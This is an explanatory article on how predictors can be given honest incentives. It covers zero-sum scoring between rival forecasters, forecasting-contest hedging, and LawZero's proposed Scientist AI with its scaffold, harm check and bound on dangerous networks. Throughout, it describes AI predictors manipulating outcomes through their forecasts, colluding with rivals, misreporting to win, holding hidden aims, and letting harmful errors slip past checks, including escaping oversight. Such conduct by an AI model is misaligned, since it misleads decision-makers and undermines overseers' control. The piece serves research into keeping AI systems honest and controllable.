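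A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition with an identical copy corrected this about as well as ordinary training in which the model gets no credit for its influence on the decision. That makes sense, because two identical forecasts have the same score on every action, so neither gains from changing the decision, and only the reward for accuracy remains. Competition between the slightly different dropout forecasts worked faster and ended with better forecasts and decisions. Hudson speculates that the more accurate forecast gained from getting its action chosen, which brought neglected actions back into use.

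The main result held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, switched to the Brier score or used more than two predictors. But the experiments tested small networks whose manipulation came directly from the training method. They do not show what a model would do if it understood the contest and reasoned about its rival.

### Forecasts without a list of actions

A newspaper that forecasts a bank run has no list of actions to ask about, but it could still score two predictors against each other. Suppose it publishes the average of their forecasts, and each percentage point added to the average raises the chance of a run by *a* percentage points. Both predictors start at the same fixed point, a forecast that is correct once published.

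If one of them adds d to its forecast, the average rises by d/2 and the chance of the event by ad/2. That predictor is now d − ad/2 away from the true chance, and its rival is ad/2 away. Both have the same penalty from uncertainty, which cancels, so under the Brier score the change in the first predictor's expected payment is

−(d − ad/2)² + (ad/2)² = −(1 − a)d².

This is negative whenever a is below 1. In the previous section, a single forecaster with an influence of 0.2 did best by reporting 23.3% when the honest forecast was 30%. Against a rival who reported 30%, that forecast would lose 0.0036.

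If a is above 1, the sign changes and a predictor gains by leaving the fixed point. This happens at the bank's middle fixed point of 60%, where the influence is about 1.2. The fixed point at 90% fails because a predictor there can beat its rival by 0.064 if it says 0%, which pulls the average down to 45% and the chance of a run to about 41%. Only the shared forecast of 10% survives. This is lucky for the bank, because if the middle fixed point had been at 40%, the shared forecast of 90% would have survived instead.

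The newspaper could instead publish one predictor's forecast, x, and keep the other's secret until the outcome is known. The secret predictor does best to report the actual chance of a run, f(x), so the published one expects a payment of −(x − f(x))². This payment is highest, at zero, at any fixed point, where x = f(x). The published predictor therefore no longer gains by announcing that a run is certain, but it expects the same payment for a forecast of 10% as for one of 90%, so competition gives it no reason to prefer the outcome that is better for the bank. With conditional forecasts, the decision-maker makes that choice.

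### What the rivals must have in common

The main theorem requires the predictors to share beliefs. Chen and colleagues give an example of what can happen when they don't. A manager is choosing between two developers, A and B. One predictor knows that A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B has an 80% chance. Its rival believes A's chance is 60% and is right about B. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and the better-informed predictor earns nothing, because its extra knowledge concerns A.

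If the manager averages the forecasts, that predictor can lower the average for B to 64.5% by reporting 49%. This is just below the 65% average for A, so the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the predictor earns 0.022 for its more accurate forecast about A. The optimistic rule prevents this lie but not others. If the rival had reported 50% for A, the predictor could have got A hired by reporting 81% for A, and would still have beaten the rival by 0.047.

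Hudson describes the case where the predictors have different information as an open problem. One way to give them the same beliefs is to use two copies of the same model. But the rule works only if each copy treats the other's report as fixed, and a model might realize that its copy will report whatever it does. If the two always give identical reports, both score zero whatever they report, so the rule gives them no reason to be honest.

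Predictors that are not identical could also collude. If both say 24% for the first project in Othman and Sandholm's example, the decision-maker takes the second and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest, so neither loses by the agreement while both keep to it. Either could break it by saying 50% for the first project, which would earn 0.158 and get that project chosen. The agreement is stable if each values the second project at more than 0.158, or if they expect to meet again and can punish each other. Training should weaken collusion if the copies sometimes break the agreement by chance, since it would reinforce the reports that broke it.

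A single predictor can also get the action it prefers chosen, if it cares enough about the decision, because the optimistic rule uses the highest forecast for each action. Saying just over 50% for the second project gets it chosen and lowers the predictor's expected score by about 0.13. If that project's true chance were 48%, the same forecast would lower the score by only 0.0008, although the decision-maker would then lose very little by choosing it.

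The argument also assumes that the predictors reach an equilibrium. Hudson sets aside how they would get there, on the grounds that honesty by everyone is always an equilibrium. Until they reach one, honest mistakes could seriously mislead an optimistic decision-maker, who chooses the action with the highest forecast. Suppose two predictors assess 100 equally good actions, and their forecasts have independent errors of about 5 percentage points. The highest of the 200 forecasts will be about 14 points too high on average. Averaging the two forecasts for each action would reduce this error.

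Finally, the predictors must have no way to change the outcome except through their forecasts. Competition removes a predictor's incentive to make the world predictable, but a predictor that can affect the outcome in other ways has an incentive to surprise its rivals. The employee in the earlier example forecasts whether her project will finish late, and she can delay it. If a rival says there is a 20% chance that it will be late, zero-sum scoring with Brier penalties gives her 0.04 for saying 0% and making sure it finishes on time, but 0.64 for saying 100% and making sure it finishes late.

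### Is the rival necessary?

When Hudson first proposed the idea, Caspar Oesterheld questioned what it added to decision scoring rules, which reward a single predictor according to how well the decision turns out. Those rules also lead to the best action being chosen and give the predictor no reason to lie about the rest. He suggested a simpler way to use two predictors to get the full forecast too. One recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to the action's success. The other forecasts the result of that action and is rewarded by an ordinary proper score. Neither controls both the choice and the forecast, so both can be honest even if their beliefs differ.

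Hudson replied that zero-sum scoring can reward a predictor without anyone having to specify the decision-maker's values. If we could specify them properly, we could train an AI system to pursue them directly and wouldn't need the forecasts. Hudson also thought it safer for a person to look at the predicted outcomes and choose than for a predictor to aim at a formula for what the person wants.

Oesterheld answered that a person can look at the forecasts and choose under either method. To reward results, the decision-maker only has to judge the outcome that happens, after it has happened. Zero-sum scoring requires judging whole probability distributions over outcomes, which are very large, and predictors might look for actions whose distributions look good to a human but aren't.

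Oesterheld seems right that choosing from forecasts is not an advantage unique to zero-sum scoring. But rewarding a predictor for results gives it an interest in how those results are rated. Hudson points out that such rewards can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's values or ability to report them. An AI system rewarded according to someone's satisfaction might recommend an action that leaves that person easily satisfied. Zero-sum scoring needs only a faithful record of the outcome, but it depends on the rivals having the same beliefs. Which method is safer depends on whether it is easier to protect the rating or to match the predictors' knowledge. Oesterheld acknowledged that zero-sum scoring also works for a wider range of preferences, but doubted that this mattered much. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* reaches a partly similar result for one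 expert, showing that a recommendation alone can reveal the best action for a broad class of preferences.

### Prizes for coming first

Zero-sum scoring rewards predictors for how far they beat their rivals. Most contests reward only rank, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which it believes has a 20% chance. If it reports 95% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which raises its estimated chance of winning to 80%.

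Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games, said he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that having many questions does not always make a contest honest, contrary to what some people have assumed. In its example, the best forecaster is rightly 90% confident in its answer to each question, and everyone else says 50%. Under the Brier score, the best forecaster loses if it reports 90% and more than 30% of its answers are wrong. If it reports 70% every time, it loses only if more than 40% are wrong. With 32 questions, this caution reduces its chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 180,000.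 The gain is tiny, but a forecaster that cares only about winning will misstate every probability by 20 points to get it. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if both are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about each other's forecasts. Such uncertainty is less likely in long contests, where the better forecaster tends to build a large lead.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting the only best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. A fixed number of questions has only finitely many combinations of outcomes, and a report either wins or loses on each. Since there are infinitely many possible reports, many of them must win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster can choose freely among those.

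Their solution is a lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the contest adds 1/n times the difference between that forecaster's score and the average score of the others, using a proper score between 0 and 1. They took this comparison from a 2004 scoring rule by Kilgour and Gerchak, and Hudson uses it too. The lottery turns the zero-sum score into a chance of winning, so forecasters have the best chance when they report honestly.

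In the example with two forecasters, suppose the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The forecaster who believes 80% then has a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if it reports 95%. This incentive to be honest is weak, and it gets weaker as more forecasters enter. With 100 forecasters, the same lie would lower the chance of winning by only about 1 in 4,400. The log score would penalize some lies more heavily, but its penalties have no upper limit, so they can't be converted into chances of winning.

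The lottery is also not very good at finding the best forecaster, who can never have more than a 2/n chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues improve on this by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But the proof that honesty is best requires the forecasters to treat the questions as independent, which they would have no reason to do if many of the questions depended on the same election.

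## A predictor designed to have only one correct output

Competition between predictors works best if they share the same beliefs, but it doesn't determine what those beliefs should be. The Scientist AI is a plan for setting them from outside. Its designers would choose a broad set of hypotheses about the world, give each one a probability before looking at any data, and update these probabilities on a fixed collection of records. Every well-defined question would then have one correct probability, and the designers would train a neural network to approximate it.

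The plan comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system meeting their requirements would be very unlikely to develop harmful aims of its own. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building such a system.

### Separating claims from facts

A model trained to continue human text can learn to repeat common mistakes. The Scientist AI's training data would therefore have two kinds of record. A factual record would contain a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement. Almost everything else would be recorded as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A record that the society said this is true whether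 or not the Earth is accelerating upward.

The truth of the claim itself becomes a latent variable, something the data don't show directly and the predictor has to infer. When the predictor explains why somebody said x, it must always consider whether x is true. Suppose an inspector reports that a levee is sound. Before the report, the chance that it was sound was 90%. The inspector would write a favorable report 95% of the time if the levee were sound and 60% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance after the report is

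0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 93%.

If nine newspapers repeat the report without checking it, the chance stays at 93%. A model that mistook them for nine more inspections would put it at 99.9%. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) makes the same point about a flood of web pages saying that the Earth is flat. The system would learn about the people who wrote the pages, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape.

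Sorting the records correctly matters because Bayesian updating treats every record as certain. If somebody files "the levee is sound" as a fact, its probability becomes 100%, and no later report of cracks can lower it. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and recommend quality checks. They specify what the sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished method. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed with a suggestion that existing language models could label the sources and draw up a cautious list of facts, with some human oversight. Those models would then help decide which statements the new system can't doubt.

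### One target for every question

The prior is the set of probabilities given to the hypotheses before seeing the data, and the posterior is the set updated on the data. If P₀ is the prior and D is the data, the correct answer to "how likely is y, given x?" is P₀(y | x, D). The predictor's answer is Q(y | x). Bengio and colleagues require a training loss J that is zero if Q matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise.

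This design resembles a strictly proper scoring rule in that only one answer is best. But a scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting its own probability, even a mistaken one. Here the correct output is the posterior, regardless of the network's current estimate, so a network that outputs 70% when the posterior is 40% has not finished learning.

The requirement also covers combinations of events. "Both hospitals will overflow" is a question with its own target, so a predictor that gives each hospital a 10% chance of overflowing can't freely choose any probability from 0 to 10% for both overflowing.

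However, the loss has so far been stated only as a requirement, without a formula. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many hypotheses, so training can't measure the distance to it directly. Bengio and colleagues instead want training to reward good explanations of the records and penalize answers that are inconsistent with one another.

A second trained model, the Explainer, helps by proposing facts that might bear on a question. Suppose the predictor says directly that a levee has an 8% chance of failing. The Explainer suggests considering whether the ground is waterlogged. The predictor gives this a 30% chance, and puts the chance of failure at 30% if it is true and 2% if it isn't. The average is

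0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 10.4%.

A perfectly consistent predictor would give 10.4% both ways, and any other relevant fact would lead to the same figure. If the predictor is imperfect, the Explainer can influence the answer by choosing which facts to bring up. Fornasiere and colleagues say it doesn't matter if the Explainer sometimes produces misleading arguments, because a neutral predictor evaluates them. They are right if the predictor is consistent, but its evaluation is less reassuring while it is not.

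### No reward for what answers cause

A strictly proper rule can reward a forecaster for causing a bank run, so Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers, whether real, predicted or desired. The ban also covers choosing between finished versions, so a developer may not publish the forecasts of twenty models and keep the one with the best score. Events after deployment can enter the data only as ordinary records for a later training run.

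The predictor may still forecast what its answers would cause. In the bank example, it would learn to answer questions such as "if the newspaper published a forecast of 60%, how likely would a run be?" Each possible forecast has a separate question with one correct answer, so the forecast's effect on depositors doesn't create several correct answers to the same question.

A mathematical version of the rule, called consequence invariance, requires training to treat two possible futures alike if the prior gives no reason to distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast is between 25% and 75%, the chance that the number goes up equals the forecast, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it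 was above 10.

In this example, the possible futures above zero mirror those below it. A predictor that respects the symmetry and gives 75% at +5 must therefore give 25% at −5, so it can't steer towards +10 from both sides. It can still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require only the training process to respect such symmetries, since the errors of a half-trained network will usually break them. They admit that even this requirement would be hard to verify from a system's behavior.

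### What the outside code decides

Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, queries the predictor and controls which answers are released. For the bank, the scaffold could query the predictor for the probability of a run after each possible forecast and find the three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. It must then select one using explicit criteria that people can audit. A rule to prefer the lowest chance of harm would select 10%.

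If no fixed point exists, the code can release the forecast that comes closest to being correct. In the earlier example of social distancing and a Covid-19 wave, that forecast is exactly 50%, and a wave is certain once it is released.

Before releasing an answer, the code also has the predictor estimate how much the release would increase the risk of a specified harm, compared with releasing nothing. The code measures this increase in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold, the code outputs "noprediction" instead of a probability. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run if no forecast is released, and the threshold is 0.5.

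| Forecast to be released | Chance of a run after release | Increase in log-odds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 (the risk falls) | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 1.25 | noprediction |
| 90% | 90% | 3.04 | noprediction |

Measuring risk in log-odds makes this check strict about rare harms. At the same threshold, the code would withhold an answer that doubled a one-in-a-million risk (an increase of 0.69 in log-odds) but release one that raised a risk from 30% to 40% (an increase of 0.44). The check also treats silence as the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say cases where silence is risky need separate treatment.

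The discretion over fixed points has moved to whoever writes the criteria. Few people would object to a 10% forecast for the bank. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours a harder example, an election in which voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. To apply a rule of least harm, somebody would have to decide which winner would be more harmful. Withholding the forecast avoids that decision but leaves the question of who will win unanswered.

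### A bound on dangerous predictors

Real training doesn't reach zero loss, and many networks have nearly the same loss. As the section on laboratory tests showed, a forecaster can shift its reports by a few points with almost no increase in loss. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a near-optimal network whose errors are dangerous, rather than trying to eliminate near-optimal networks.

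A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers over a whole deployment would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, by more than a set limit compared with answering nothing. The probabilities come from the posterior. The comparison assumes the harm check is running, so a dangerous predictor is one whose mistakes get past the check.

The next step is to sort all the networks that random initialization could produce into bands with similar losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. Training changes which networks are likely within a band, so let C be the largest factor by which it can multiply the share of dangerous networks in a band. At every stage of training, the chance that the predictor is dangerous is at most C × R.

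Here is an invented example in which C is 50.

| Loss band | Share of training runs now in the band | Dangerous share at initialization | Largest dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 1 in a million | 50 in a million |
| Medium | 30% | 2 in a million | 100 in a million |
| High | 10% | 0.5 in a million | 25 in a million |

The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 25 = 62.5 in a million. R is 2 in a million, so the theorem gives a simpler limit of 100 in a million. The theorem holds because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

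This part is proved, but the proof doesn't establish whether C and R are small. The theorem requires only that C be finite. If R were 1 in a million and C were a million, the theorem would still hold, but it would only limit the chance to at most 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be directly calculated in practice.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument that R is small depends on serious harm requiring many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users requires sending each of them 100 unsafe messages, so the predictor must wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of the networks in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

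Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because the illustration does assume it. A network that had wrongly learned that gradual flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. If 1 in 10,000 networks had learned this, R would be at least 1 in 10,000.

An appendix gives a geometric argument instead. It treats a network's errors on a million questions as a direction in a million-dimensional space and assumes that all directions are equally likely. If 10,000 of the questions matter for some harm, they account for 1% of the total squared error on average. By the appendix's formula, the share of networks in which they account for 2% or more is below 10^−849. But as Bengio and colleagues note, this argument can fail too if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss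 hardly changes. Many networks with the same loss would then have those errors.

The design also requires training to give safety questions substantial weight, so that harmful errors show up in the loss. Suppose the loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the posterior, averaged over a billion questions, and a predictor is wrong by 50 percentage points on 10,000 of them. Those errors add only 0.0000025 to the loss. If a million safety questions, including those 10,000, together received a tenth of the total weight, the same errors would add 0.00025, a hundred times as much.

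The argument for a small C is that training never receives a signal about consequences, so it could favor dangerous networks only by accident. But accuracy and danger might be related. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to pursue goals, because goal-pursuing systems are more general than collections of simple rules. One reader objected that the essay's examples start with a goal-seeking agent locked in a box, whereas developers usually make predictors by fitting a model to past observations.

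Bengio and colleagues respond to a similar worry by arguing that a network with hidden aims must still match the posterior to reach zero loss, at which point its aims can't affect any answer. Before then, it can pursue them only through errors, which the loss penalizes. This answers the worry about a fully trained predictor, but the bound is supposed to cover partly trained ones. If goal-seeking networks were faster at learning to predict, training might favor them even though nobody rewarded their goals.

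Anyone who doubts that C is small can rely on a weaker result. As training approaches the posterior, the system becomes as safe as one that used the posterior itself. The result doesn't rule out danger earlier in training. It also assumes that deploying the posterior with the harm check would be safe, which isn't guaranteed even if each answer passes the check. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds would be about 148 times as high.

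Researchers could test the theory by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous networks, or by checking whether features visible to the training algorithm, such as the slope of the loss, predict which networks are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks in a band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Low-loss bands would be especially hard to study, because a randomly initialized network almost never predicts well.

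### Claims that no outcome can settle

A scoring rule can score a forecast only once the outcome is known. People's intentions and beliefs often matter for safety, but nobody observes them directly, so a question such as whether the levee inspector believed his own report may never be resolved.

The Scientist AI handles such claims like other latent variables. Suppose the inspector would have written a favorable report 95% of the time if he believed the levee was sound and 40% of the time if he didn't. If the prior probability that he believed it is 80%, the posterior given a favorable report is 90%. The prior and the data determine this figure, so training has a correct answer to aim at even if no one ever learns what the inspector believed.

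The predictor can also judge statements about the posterior, such as "the posterior probability that the inspector was sincere is between 85% and 95%". This is a mathematical claim that is either true or false once the prior and the data are fixed. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, similarly proposed asking whether the probability of future harm lies in a stated range. But checking such an answer could take an impossible amount of computation.

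The prior also matters more here than in weather forecasting. With a prior of 50% instead of 80%, the same evidence gives a posterior of 70%. Two weather forecasters with different priors would usually converge after enough days, but evidence about the inspector's private beliefs may run out while the answers are still far apart. The single correct answer then depends on which prior someone chose.

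Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be neutral, and suggest one that favors hypotheses with short descriptions. In a standard prior of this kind, each extra binary digit in a description halves the hypothesis's probability. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A hypothesis that takes ten more digits in one programming language than in another starts with about a thousandth of the probability in the first language. Large amounts of relevant data can overcome this difference, but there may not be enough for claims like the inspector's sincerity. Bengio and colleagues set aside the possibility that somebody designs the prior or the data to produce harmful answers.

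The predictor might also contain knowledge that it doesn't report. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by stating its explanations in ordinary language and using them in its predictions, but knowledge left out of those explanations could stay hidden in the network. In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that such a system might answer "unknown" even when it has the relevant knowledge, but that people could trust its confident answers.

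Bengio and colleagues make this more precise in the later paper. They prove that failures such as answering above 95% when the posterior is below 90% become rare with enough training. But this follows almost immediately from their assumption that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask.

### Vague questions and changing meanings

This requires the question to have a definite meaning. A greeting or a statement of taste doesn't qualify, so the system would have to turn "Red is the best color" into a record of who said it. A factual question can also be too vague to have one correct probability. The earlier question about a severe flu season had answers of 76%, 19% and close to zero, depending on the definition.

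Bengio's reply in the 80,000 Hours interview was that the predictor would spread its belief over the possible meanings. If it gave the three definitions weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, it would say

0.5 × 76% + 0.4 × 19% + 0.1 × 0% = 46%.

This single answer isn't the chance of a severe season under any of the definitions, so a health official would learn more from the three separate figures. The weights also depend on how people used the word "severe" in the training data, so whoever selects the data influences the answer.

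Spreading belief across readings works better in the harm check, where a vague question should lead to caution. Suppose an answer is harmless on one reading and certain to cause harm on another, which has a weight of 2%. If the risk without the answer is 1 in 10,000, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by 5.3, so any threshold below that would block it. This works only if the predictor has identified the dangerous reading.

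Meanings could also drift during training. The network might come to use "the levee is sound" to mean something slightly different, such as "engineers would approve the levee". Bengio and colleagues expect the wide range of data to prevent this, since a word with the wrong meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, measurements and statements that contradict it. But in the 2025 talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out drift, and suggested comparing the system's use of words with an ordinary language model's.

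### From requirements to a working system

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in this design, but that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. It doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, people who misuse honest answers, or larger systems that use the predictor to choose actions. Bengio and colleagues also leave open what happens when several such predictors interact.

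Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reported that critics doubt the design would be technically sound in practice and fear it will arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing quickly. In response, Bengio proposes starting with a predictor that checks the actions of existing AI agents, which needs less computing power than a full replacement for them.

LawZero also plans to try the new training method on existing language models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this would give up the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch. The bound depends on starting from a randomly initialized network, and an existing model might already have the kind of hidden aims that the design is meant to prevent. The experiments could still show whether the method makes models more honest without making them less capable. Bengio hopes that good results will persuade someone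 to pay for training a full-sized predictor from scratch.
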